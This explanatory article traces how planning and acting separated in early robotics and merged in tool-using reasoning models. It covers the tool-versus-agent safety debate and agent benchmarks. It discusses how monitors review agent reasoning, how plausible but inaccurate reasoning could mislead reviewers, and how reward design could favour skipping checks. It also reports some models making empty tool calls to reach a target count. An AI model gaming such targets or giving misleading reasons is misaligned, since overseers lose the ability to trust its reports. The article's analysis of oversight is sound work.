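# How tool-using reasoning models blur planning and acting, and what this means for safety

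## What are planning and acting, and why did keeping them apart seem safer?

A tool-using reasoning model is an AI system that works on a task by writing some reasoning, running a search or a command, reading the result, and reasoning again. Planning and acting were separate in many older AI systems and in an influential idea about AI safety. The system produced a complete plan, and then someone or something carried it out. This order helps with safety because people can check the finished plan before anything happens.

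### Basic terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives in a useful way. On its own, it only produces more text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The text it writes for itself before or between actions is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

In current usage, an agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools and see the results. A tool call is text the model writes to request an action, such as a search, a command or a file edit. The harness is the program that carries out tool calls, enforces permissions and adds each result, called an observation, to the text the model reads next. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the reasoning, tool calls and observations in order.

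Suppose a user asks an agent to find why a company's website loads slowly and fix it. The model writes that the server's log is a sensible place to start and issues a command to read it. The harness runs the command and returns the log, which shows that one database query keeps timing out. The model then writes that the database probably lacks an index and issues a command to add one. There was nothing about an index in the trajectory when the work began.

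A plan is a representation of intended steps that someone can inspect before any of them happens. An action changes the world outside the planner, so not every tool call is an action. Reading the log leaves the website as it was, while adding the index alters the database. A "state-changing action" is a tool call that alters something outside the model, whatever its purpose.

### Sense, plan, act

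In robotics, separating planning from acting was a way to divide up the engineering work. Erann Gat's 1992 paper *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* describes how the classical approach to controlling a mobile robot splits the task into sensing, planning and acting components. Sensors update an internal description of the world, a planner uses it to work out a sequence of steps, and a controller carries them out.

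The Stanford Research Institute built a well-known early example, a wheeled robot called Shakey, in a project that ran from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes its television camera, range-finder, touch sensors and radio link to a large computer. The computer modelled the robot's surroundings with logical statements about which room each box was in, which doors connected which rooms, and so on. One set of experiments started with 170 of these statements.

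A program called STRIPS, described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), did the planning. For each action available to the robot, STRIPS had a list of the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the statements the action would make true and the statements it would remove. Given a goal, STRIPS tried to prove that the goal already held. When the proof failed, it looked for an action whose effects would let the proof continue, took that action's preconditions as a new goal and repeated the process. For example, when asked to get a box from room 2 into room 1, it found that the robot could push the box through the door. The robot had to be in room 2 to push, and it could get there by driving through the door. The plan was therefore to drive into room 2 and then push the box into room 1. STRIPS worked all of this out in the symbolic model, without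 moving the robot.

Fikes and Nilsson (1993) note that people often cite STRIPS as a seminal framework for the classical planning problem. Its less famous companion program, PLANEX, monitored the execution of plans, so it is more relevant to what happens when a robot carries them out. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) gave three reasons why a robot needed this monitoring and could not simply run through its steps: an operation might not achieve what it should, sensors might return wrong data, and mechanical tolerances might add errors.

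PLANEX attached a set of conditions, called a kernel, to each point in the plan. The kernel for step *i* contains what must already be true if the rest of the plan, from step *i* onwards, is to succeed. For a plan of *n* steps, the final kernel K(n+1) contains the statements that prove the task complete. The earlier ones follow by working backwards:

K(i) = P(i) ∪ [K(i+1) − A(i)]

Here P(i) is the set of statements that STRIPS used to prove the preconditions of step *i*, and A(i) is the set of statements that step *i* makes true. Before every action, PLANEX tested the kernels from last to first. If the final kernel held, the task was complete. Otherwise, the robot executed the step for the first kernel found to hold, regardless of which step it had executed before. If no kernel held, PLANEX called STRIPS to replan.

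Fikes showed the effect by tracing how he expected one run to go. The task is to bring three boxes together, and STRIPS produces six steps: go to box 1, push it to box 2, enter the next room, go to box 3, push box 3 into the first room, and push it to box 2. The robot's model doesn't show that box 1 is already beside box 2, that another box is in the way, or that the door to the next room is closed. The robot bumps into the unrecorded box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries the first step again. When it doesn't find box 1 where it expected, it takes another picture and corrects the model. PLANEX can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the push. At the closed door no kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a five-step detour through a third room, and the robot then returns to the last step of the original plan.

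The robot attempts nine actions in this scenario. The first three fail, the next five come from a plan made after the robot set off, and only the final push is a step from the original plan that goes as projected. A person who had approved the original six steps would not have approved anything involving the third room.

The Shakey team later ran and filmed similar experiments. In one that Nilsson describes, they put a box in front of a door on the robot's route, and PLANEX switched to a route through another room without calling for a new plan. It could do this because STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with some rooms and doors left blank for PLANEX to fill in during execution.

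Fikes and colleagues also considered having the system generate a whole new plan after every step. They observed that this would remove many of the difficulties of execution, but rejected it as "too costly". An agent built on a language model can write new reasoning after every observation, as in ReAct, a 2022 method for combining reasoning with tool use.

### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop control. An open-loop controller issues commands without measuring their effects, while a closed-loop controller uses those measurements to choose its next commands. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, so it will burn thin bread. A thermostat is closed-loop because it responds to the temperature of the room it heats.

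Feedback may change only how a robot carries out a step, as when Shakey steered around an obstacle. It may also change which step comes next, or replace the steps altogether. The more of the plan feedback can change, the less people can predict by reading the plan in advance. Better engineering does not remove the need for feedback. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* points out that a computer can do only a finite amount of computation in a finite time, that sensors cannot see behind walls, and that no theory of a domain predicts everything important in it.

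### Tool AI and agent AI

Even so, separating planning from acting appeals to anyone worried about what a powerful system might do. If a planner produces a complete plan and stops, a reviewer can take as long as necessary to examine it and compare it with alternatives. If the reviewer rejects the plan, only the effort of planning is wasted.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built an argument about AI risk on this idea. Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One objection was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. An agent then executes that action. A tool summarises the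 calculation for a person, including the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. Programmers can make a program display its chosen action instead of executing it wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows.

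The forum post *Tools versus agents* illustrates why it helps to display an AI's plans before acting on them. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees both plans before either is carried out can reject the first.

Karnofsky also addressed the objection that a tool may need more data to compare options well, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed, though it might have a predetermined set of safe, simple actions for getting more, such as Google queries. It would propose any further collection to a person, and people could drop parts of that review once experience had shown that they were working as intended. Those permitted queries would now be called tool calls, and Karnofsky's answer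 holds only as long as someone can say in advance which of them are safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. He mainly objected that "show the user a plan" is easy to say in English but hard to implement. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search tree with billions of branches, and a planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein whose shape no human could verify. If designers required plans that people understand, the system would be selecting its explanations for their effect on people's beliefs. He borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, the system reports that death is certain, and the patient's despair makes the report come true at no expense. He also disputed that software naturally gives advice rather than acting, since computers reallocate memory without asking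 anyone and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would not stay tools, even if they were safer than agents. One reason is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, so competitors have a reason to remove the overseer. Agents should also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult an outside database will usually give better answers than one that only uses the inputs it is given. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Eric Drexler disagreed, arguing in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically.

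Karnofsky came to agree with the critics in part. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from 2016, Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make effective agents much easier to build than effective tools. Modern methods also seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. Karnofsky now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, but did not rule it out.

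A language model alone resembles one of Karnofsky's tools because it only outputs text. The harness makes it an agent by executing some of that text. A developer can still have the harness show each tool call to a user for approval instead of executing it immediately, but the user then sees only one step at a time, and later steps may not exist yet.

### Four assumptions

The case that separation makes AI safer depends on four assumptions:

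1. Planning changes nothing outside the planner.
2. The plan is settled before the first action.
3. Execution follows the plan.
4. A reviewer can tell from the plan what the system will do and why.

Each of them helps make the review useful. If planning has effects of its own, the review comes too late to prevent them. If the plan is unfinished, the reviewer has approved only a draft, and if execution departs from the plan, the reviewer has approved actions that never happen. If nobody can interpret the plan, approval is a formality. Yudkowsky's examples concern this last problem, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

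Shakey satisfied only some of these conditions. The robot stood still while STRIPS searched, and a reviewer could look up exactly what each operator required and changed. But PLANEX repeated, skipped and replaced steps as it went. Its designers chose not to keep the plan fixed because a plan that ignored a closed door would fail to bring the boxes together. This carried little risk because every replacement plan used the same short list of actions with stated effects, and the robot moved slowly through a few rooms. An agent with access to a command line has no comparably short list, which makes what people can learn from its plan and reasoning far more important.

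### The case for mixing planning and acting

The closed door also supports the opposite view. A plan written in advance relies on guesses about things the planner has not yet seen, and feedback replaces those guesses with facts. An agent could do damage by following an approved plan exactly, for instance by deleting a folder that the plan wrongly described as empty. Karnofsky made the general point in the same post that proposed tool AI, writing that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was criticizing the hope of designing a safe and all-powerful agent on theory alone, but the reasoning applies equally to a plan that a person has read and approved.

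Reasoning written between actions may also help the reviewer. In the website example, an honest plan written at the start could have been little more than "find the fault and fix it", which gives a reviewer almost nothing to object to. The trajectory contains the log, the stated reason for suspecting the database and the command that followed. A monitor (a person or program that reviews an agent's reasoning, actions or both) can compare each stated reason with the observation before it and the action after it. This gives the monitor more to check than an advance plan would, and it concerns the situation the agent has met rather than an imagined one.

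The disagreement between the two views is therefore largely about timing and honesty. Later reasoning appears after earlier actions have taken effect, so it can prevent harm only if a monitor reads it before the next state-changing action runs. It must also reflect what is driving the agent's behaviour, because a reviewer who reads a plausible but inaccurate reason may be worse off than one who reads none.

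## How do reasoning models think and use tools in a single loop?

Early work on language models mostly treated reasoning and acting as separate abilities. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasoned in writing and then answered from memory. Other systems had a language model choose actions without writing any reasoning between them. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two by showing a model a few examples in which reasoning and tool calls alternate.

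### ReAct

In the usual description of an agent, it receives an observation o(t) at each step *t* and chooses an action a(t) from a set A. The choice depends on its context, which is everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions:

Â = A ∪ L

Here L is the space of language, so at any step the agent can write a sentence instead of acting on its environment. A thought is an action taken from L. It adds text to the context, which the model reads before choosing its next action, but it returns no observation and affects nothing outside the agent.

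Thinking is harmless in itself, as the case for separating planning from acting assumes. But reasoning models no longer finish planning before they start acting. A model may divide a goal into parts, take several actions, then think again and replace a part that has failed.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it further. The HotpotQA dataset has questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and the Fever dataset has claims to check against Wikipedia. For these two datasets, the researchers wrote a handful of example trajectories and gave the model three tools: one to open a Wikipedia page, one to find a phrase on it and one to submit an answer.

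ReAct answered 27.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% for reasoning alone, but did better on Fever, with 60.9% against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, half from each method. Hallucination, meaning invented facts or reasoning, accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of the failures with ReAct, which could look up facts on Wikipedia. However, reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In one common pattern, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

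The gains were larger on tasks that require many actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent finds and moves objects around a simulated house, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than a million products. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the ALFWorld games, 34 percentage points more than a system trained on expert demonstrations. On WebShop, it bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, which Yao and colleagues report as 10 points above the best earlier result.

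Those comparisons are between different systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of the thoughts. In a closer test, PaLM received the same examples with the thoughts removed. Its success rate was 45% on ALFWorld, again with the best prompt, and 30.1% on WebShop.

### Did the interleaving matter?

Removing the thoughts shows whether they help, but not whether they need to come between the actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by changing the worked examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts. In one version, they moved all the thoughts in each example before the first action. An agent cannot know in advance where it will find an object, so they reworded the thoughts as conditions, such as what to do once it finds a spray bottle. In another, they replaced useful thoughts with a placebo that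 told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also tried examples of a different kind of household task from the one the agent had to do.

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the same researchers added a version with no thoughts. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games that each model completed.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
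|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came first than with ReAct, and GPT-4 did best with no thoughts. Every model failed almost completely when the examples showed a different task, even though the tasks share most of their actions. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct worked because the examples closely resembled the test, so the models could copy a pattern. They also found that GPT-3.5-Instruct followed a thought with an invalid action 40% of the time.

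This is good evidence against crediting ReAct's gains to interleaved thoughts in general. It is weaker evidence that the content of the thoughts is irrelevant, because Claude Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo. Claude succeeded in only four more of its 60 games with ReAct than with thoughts written first. No version exceeded 8% on WebShop, so those results are weak evidence about which kind of thought works best.

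The experiment also let an agent with all its thoughts at the start see the result of every action before choosing the next one. Its opening thoughts worked as a general procedure: search each place in turn, pick up the object, and take it to its destination. Bhambri and colleagues note that this was possible only because ALFWorld does not change dynamically. Such a procedure is much harder to write in advance for a fault whose cause is unknown.

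### From prompting to training

The models in these experiments had to learn the loop from a few examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already found that training could make a large difference. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best method, and the smaller one then outperformed every prompting method on a model almost eight times its size.

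Training on examples still requires someone or something to produce good trajectories. Reinforcement learning removes much of that work, because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Developers can choose to reward only the outcome and let the model learn when to think and when to call a tool.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to a model with a search engine. The instructions tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information and allow it to search as often as it wants. They do not tell it how to divide up a question or when a search is worthwhile. A training attempt proceeds as follows:

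1. The model writes its reasoning and then either a search query or an answer, with special markers around each.
2. If it has written a query, the harness pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text.
3. The model continues from the longer text, and may search again.
4. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
5. A simple program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it does not.

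If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A trajectory can therefore contain sentences that look like the model's own reasoning but come from the harness.

Training then adjusts the model to increase

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward R for a trajectory *y* produced in response to a question *x*. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model in training, π, for moving too far from the original model, π_ref. KL measures how much their outputs differ.

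In one of Jin and colleagues' two training methods, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. One attempt finds the director's name but guesses the wrong birthplace. Another finds the name, notes that the birthplace is still missing and searches again. Only the second attempt earns a reward, so training makes all the text the model wrote in it more likely, including the decision to search again, without anyone having to label that decision as good.

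The trajectory also includes search results, which the model did not write. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude them from the loss calculation, so that training changes how the model searches and reasons without teaching it to produce text like the retrieved passages.

Across seven sets of questions, the larger trained model scored 41% higher, and the smaller one 20% higher, in relative terms, than methods that gave the same models retrieved text without this training. Some of those methods already prompted the models to alternate between reasoning and searching. *ReSearch* (2025) used a similar approach and also needed no labelled examples of reasoning.

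OpenAI brought this kind of training to a widely used product in April 2025 with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason about when and how to use tools. Asked about California's summer energy use, o3 could search for public data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. It could change course and search again if the first results were not enough. The OpenAI system card for the models describes them as using tools within their chains of thought, for instance to crop an image while interpreting it. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT, but later agents work in much the same way.

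### Rewards for long tasks

A single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax describes training agents on trajectories that may contain thousands of actions. A failure at the end says little about which of those actions caused it. MiniMax therefore adds two other rewards to the one for performance:

R(t) = α · R_process(t) + β · R_speed(t) + R_performance(t)

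The process reward penalises badly formatted tool calls and mixed languages, and favours well-structured reasoning. The speed reward compares the time taken with a reference time, which encourages the agent to run independent tool calls in parallel. The numbers α and β set the weights of these two rewards. Training credits each step only with the rewards from that point on, because a step cannot affect what came before it.

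These choices affect the kind of reasoning the model learns to write. Search-R1's reward depends only on the answer, so training favours any text that leads to correct answers, whether or not it describes what the model goes on to do. MiniMax does reward the form of the reasoning, but none of its examples checks whether an agent's actions match its stated plan. A reward for speed could also favour skipping a slow check, unless the performance reward penalises the resulting mistakes.

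MiniMax's mathematical description of training also combines planning and action more closely than ReAct's does. In ReAct, a thought and a tool call are separate choices from one enlarged set of actions. For M2, a single action is everything the model writes before it stops, which may include reasoning, a tool call, or both. The program that updates the model therefore treats reasoning and the tool call that follows it as one unit.

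### Interleaved reasoning

Reasoning that alternates with tool calls within one task, and that the model can still read at later steps, is called interleaved reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* writes the resulting trajectory as

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

At step *t*, the model writes reasoning r(t) and takes action a(t), and the harness returns observation o(t). The model reads the whole history, including its own earlier reasoning, before writing each new piece of reasoning.

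Two common alternatives are front-loaded and stateless reasoning. In front-loaded reasoning, the model does all its reasoning before the first action, as in designs that write a complete plan first, so it cannot adapt that reasoning to what the tools return. In stateless reasoning, the model thinks at every step, but the harness deletes its earlier thoughts. The model can respond to the latest observation but has to work out again what it was trying to do.

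MiniMax describes each turn of its loop as planning, acting and reflecting. In the notation above, however, only one piece of reasoning, r(t+1), comes between an observation and the next action. The model uses it both to assess what happened at step *t* and to decide what to do at step *t*+1. A monitor looking for the plan has to find it among comments on results, and the plan may cover only the next step.

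### Why earlier reasoning has to be carried forward

A language model retains nothing about a task between tool calls, so after each call the harness sends it the text it needs to continue. If that text leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, the model has access to its earlier commands and their results, but not to why it issued them.

Let H(t) be the history that the model reads at step *t*. When the harness keeps the reasoning, the next history is

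H(t+1) = H(t) + r(t) + a(t) + o(t)

When the program drops the reasoning, r(t) is missing from the sum. In practice, the difference can be a single line of code. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking*, a guide to software that runs language models, gives an example in which a model looks up the weather. The program adds the model's reasoning and tool call to the list of messages, then the weather report, and sends the whole list back to the model. Without the line that adds the reasoning, the program would still run and the model would still answer. The guide warns that interleaved reasoning uses more text and takes longer.

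Soon after releasing M2 in October 2025, MiniMax found that many applications were not passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it. MiniMax (2025) blamed this mainly on Chat Completions, a widely used OpenAI interface that had no way to pass reasoning back. Some developers had also left the reasoning out when using Anthropic's interface, which did allow it. OpenAI's newer Responses interface could already preserve reasoning around tool calls when o3 launched, although developers could read only a summary of it.

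MiniMax measured the effect by running M2 on five benchmarks with its earlier reasoning kept and then with it removed.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The difference was largest on Tau², where agents handle customer-service requests and must follow a company's rules. It was also large on BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts online, and smallest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. One possible reason is that a coding agent's edits and test results already record much of its progress, while a search agent may have little besides its reasoning to show which leads it has ruled out. However, MiniMax's 2026 report lists software engineering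 among the tasks that benefit most, though it gives no figures for this comparison.

The results do not show how much removing the reasoning would hurt other models. MiniMax trained M2 on trajectories that interleave reasoning with actions, so removing the reasoning both takes away information and puts the model in a situation unlike its training. Either could lower the scores, but in both cases a developer who deletes M2's reasoning between tool calls gets a worse agent.

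A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness cannot always keep the full history of a long task and may shorten or rewrite it. In its 2026 tests on BrowseComp, MiniMax dropped all the model's earlier replies and tool results whenever the text passed 30% of the maximum length. M2's training allows for such changes, and the model does not need to be told whether the history is complete or rewritten. A plan that exists only in the reasoning can therefore disappear partway through a task unless the harness or the model saves it elsewhere.

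### What the harness contributes

The loop also depends on whether the harness does what the model meant and reports the result accurately. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, call failures of either kind the "intent-execution gap". For example, a model may mean to change one line of a program, but the harness changes every line that matches. Or the harness may shorten a long test report and cut the failure the model needed to see. In both cases, the model then reasons from a false belief about what happened.

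To reduce these errors, Gupta and colleagues built a harness that rejects ambiguous edits and prompts the model for more precise ones. After a successful edit, it shows the model exactly what changed. When an output is too long, it removes the middle, because the final results and failure summaries usually come at the end. With this harness, the models matched or exceeded their developers' published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark.

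Gupta and colleagues also found that agents can reason too little or too much between actions. An agent that reasons too little explores poorly and repeats tool calls, while one that reasons too much begins to assume things about its surroundings that it could have checked, and may skip tests altogether. To address this, they encouraged the models to use tools more, but the best wording varied by model. Claude models responded well to a target such as 50 or more tool calls. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty calls until they reached the number, so the researchers told those models to use tools as much as possible instead.

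### A worked example: the slow checkout

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout is slow and fix it. The agent can read the shop's logs, query its database, edit the live shop's settings and use a copy of the shop to run load tests, which simulate many customers at once. The trace below is invented, but each row follows the order of reasoning, action and observation described above.

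| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment company is probably responding slowly. Confirm this, then shorten the time the shop waits before retrying. | Read the checkout log. | Payments take 0.3 seconds. Each order first waits about 4 seconds for a connection to the database. | Leave the payment settings alone and investigate the database. |
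| 2 | A slow query may be holding up the others. Find it and add an index. | Query the database for its open connections and running queries. | No query is slow. The checkout is using all 20 connections that its settings allow. The database accepts 100 in total and also serves the program that updates stock levels. | Do not add an index. Raise the connection limit instead. |
| 3 | A limit of 90 should be fastest, but stock updates need connections too. Try 40 and 90 with stock updates running. | Run a load test on the copy. | With 40, an order takes 0.9 seconds and nothing fails. With 90, it takes 0.8 seconds, but some stock updates fail. | Choose 40 instead of 90. |
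| 4 | The lower limit is almost as fast and leaves room for stock updates. | Change the live shop's limit from 20 to 40. | The new setting is active. | None. |
| 5 | Check that the change worked for real customers. | Read the checkout log again. | Orders now take 0.9 seconds. | None. The task is complete. |

The plan changes three times, each time because of an observation. The log rules out the payment company, the database query rules out a slow query, and the load test reveals a side effect of the higher limit. The agent makes neither of the repairs it first considered. As with Shakey's detour, approval of the original plan would not have covered the change the agent made.

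By step 4, the agent has a specific proposal backed by test results but has not yet changed the live shop. The model can write its reasoning for step 4 and the command to change the setting in a single response, so the harness would have to pause before the edit to give the owner time to review the proposal.

Other parts of the loop could also lead to a different edit in this example. If the harness deleted the reasoning from step 3, the model would still see the test results, but not its reason for running stock updates during the test. It might then treat the stock updates' failures as unimportant and choose 90. It could make the same choice if the harness cut the failures out of a long test report. If developers had trained the agent on similar tasks with a reward based only on checkout speed, the trajectory ending in 90 would have earned the higher score.

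## How much can an agent plan before it acts?

In the checkout example, the agent changed its plan three times in five steps. It could have written out every step first, as some designs require. How useful that plan would be to a reviewer depends largely on how well the agent can predict the results of its actions.

### Why uncertainty forces replanning

An agent can try to plan for every possible result before it acts. Suppose a task takes 6 steps and each step has 3 possible results. A complete plan then has to cover 3^6 = 729 sequences of results. It needs 1 choice of action for the first step, 3 for the second, 9 for the third and so on, for a total of 364 choices. An agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action makes only 6 choices.

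Alternatively, the plan can follow only the most likely path. If each step goes as expected with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps go as expected with probability p^n. With p = 0.9, the probability that the agent carries out a reviewer's approved plan unchanged is 0.53 for 6 steps and 0.12 for 20.

Real agents can do much worse than 0.9. In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) had language models write up to five actions at a time and predict the result of each. A program then compared the predictions with the actual results. They matched for 66.78% of actions in text-based simulations and 28.55% in a household simulation that used images. At 66.78% per step, a six-step path would go entirely as predicted about 9% of the time.

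The rate depends on the model and the task. Calculated from the published counts, it is about 82% for GPT-5.5 in a simulation of school science experiments and 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the ALFWorld household game. A mismatch does not always ruin a plan. However, these figures leave out actions that only gather information, such as looking inside a cupboard, because the models could not reliably predict what they would find. Such actions made up around 60% of the total.

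The count of 729 can also make planning look harder than it is, because one short, general rule can cover many possible results. The procedures written in advance for ALFWorld did this.

### From fixed plans to single steps

Designers have dealt with this uncertainty by fixing different amounts of the plan in advance.

| Design | Fixed before the first action | What triggers a revision |
|---|---|---|
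| Plan-then-execute | Every step | Nothing |
| Planner with replanner | Every step, provisionally | A failed step or an unexpected result |
| Hierarchical planner and workers | The main goal, and sometimes a list of subgoals | A subgoal that fails or proves too complex |
| Search over candidate plans | Several alternatives and a way to score them | A better score for another alternative |
| Step-by-step | The goal | Any new result |

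Plan-then-execute was common in early work with language models. Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from 2023, had a model divide a problem into parts before solving it. ReWOO, from the same year, had the model write its tool calls before it saw any results.

A plan of this kind needs placeholders for facts the model doesn't have yet. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The plan is to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts. The last step refers to "the output of step 3" rather than to a named company, so a person can check the whole plan before anyone knows the name.

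Later designs added replanning. AdaPlanner (2023) wrote checks into its plans and revised the plan when a check failed. Plan-and-Act (2025) went further by training one model to plan and another to execute. Its designers did this because language models do not learn to write accurate plans from their ordinary training, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

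In a hierarchical design, one agent divides the work and others carry out the parts. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent divide its work at any point in a task. Besides acting or writing a thought, the agent can propose subgoals and a rule for combining them. The rule may be to complete them in order and stop at the first failure, to try them until one succeeds, or to attempt them all and decide success by majority vote. A new agent handles each subgoal and can divide it again.

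ReAcTree completed 61% of a set of household tasks with Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 31% for ReAct, when both could look up where they had last seen an object. But ReAcTree's hierarchy grows during the run, so a reviewer who looked at it before the first action would find only the user's request.

Search designs compare several possibilities before choosing one. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, has a model write several partial solutions, score them and continue the best. Tree-Planner samples many whole plans, merges them into a tree and uses observations to choose between branches. On the same household tasks, it completed 9% and ReAcTree completed 61%. Choi and colleagues point out that searching over real actions usually requires a way to return to an earlier state, which is impossible after slicing an apple. An agent can search over imagined actions instead, but it then has to guess their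 results.

Some of this search has since moved into the models. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes reasoning models such as o3 as searching internally and lists "limited transparency" among their drawbacks. A person who wants to compare alternative plans, as Karnofsky's tool AI would allow, may therefore never see them listed separately.

Developers can also combine designs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hybrid that plans at a high level and then works step by step within each part. Such an agent might plan to find the cause, test a repair and apply it, without specifying any commands in advance.

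### Where a full plan is enough

Tool-using agents commonly work step by step by default, on the assumption that they need to consider each result as it arrives. Otani and colleagues tested this assumption on questions that require several lookups in a database or Wikipedia. They gave four models two nearly identical sets of instructions, one for producing the entire plan and one for producing a single action at a time. The full-plan agents replanned only when a tool call failed or returned no valid result.

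Making a full plan instead of working step by step changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In two of the other three, Gemini-3-Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with a full plan. In the last, Qwen3 scored 61.5% step by step and 51.7% with a full plan on questions from HotpotQA.

Full planning typically used between a third and a half as many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, as step-by-step planning. Most of the saving was in reading, because a step-by-step agent receives the instructions, tool descriptions and history again before every action, while a full-plan agent receives them only at the start and whenever it replans. Only GPT-5-mini also wrote less text with full planning.

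Step-by-step agents were also more likely to get stuck. On HotpotQA, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step, compared with 5.9% when it planned in full. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out all the remaining steps encourages a model to change its approach after a failure.

These tasks suit advance planning unusually well because the question implies most of the steps and the tools look up information without changing it. Otani and colleagues expect that step-by-step work may still be better for exploratory tasks. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment did not compare predictable with unpredictable settings, so it cannot show that predictability determines which design works better.

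*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for full plans. Its tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, and the model has access to every rule and the starting situation. Step-by-step runs ended at the first impossible action, and the best step-by-step agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, compared with 77.5% for the best full-plan method.

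Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent working step by step could have done at least as well as one planning in full, by reading the task, writing a complete plan and then executing it. Instead, the agents tended to commit to one action at a time, and they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. They lost the coherence of a full plan without making much use of feedback. The experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each. None of these are reasoning models, so current agents may behave differently.

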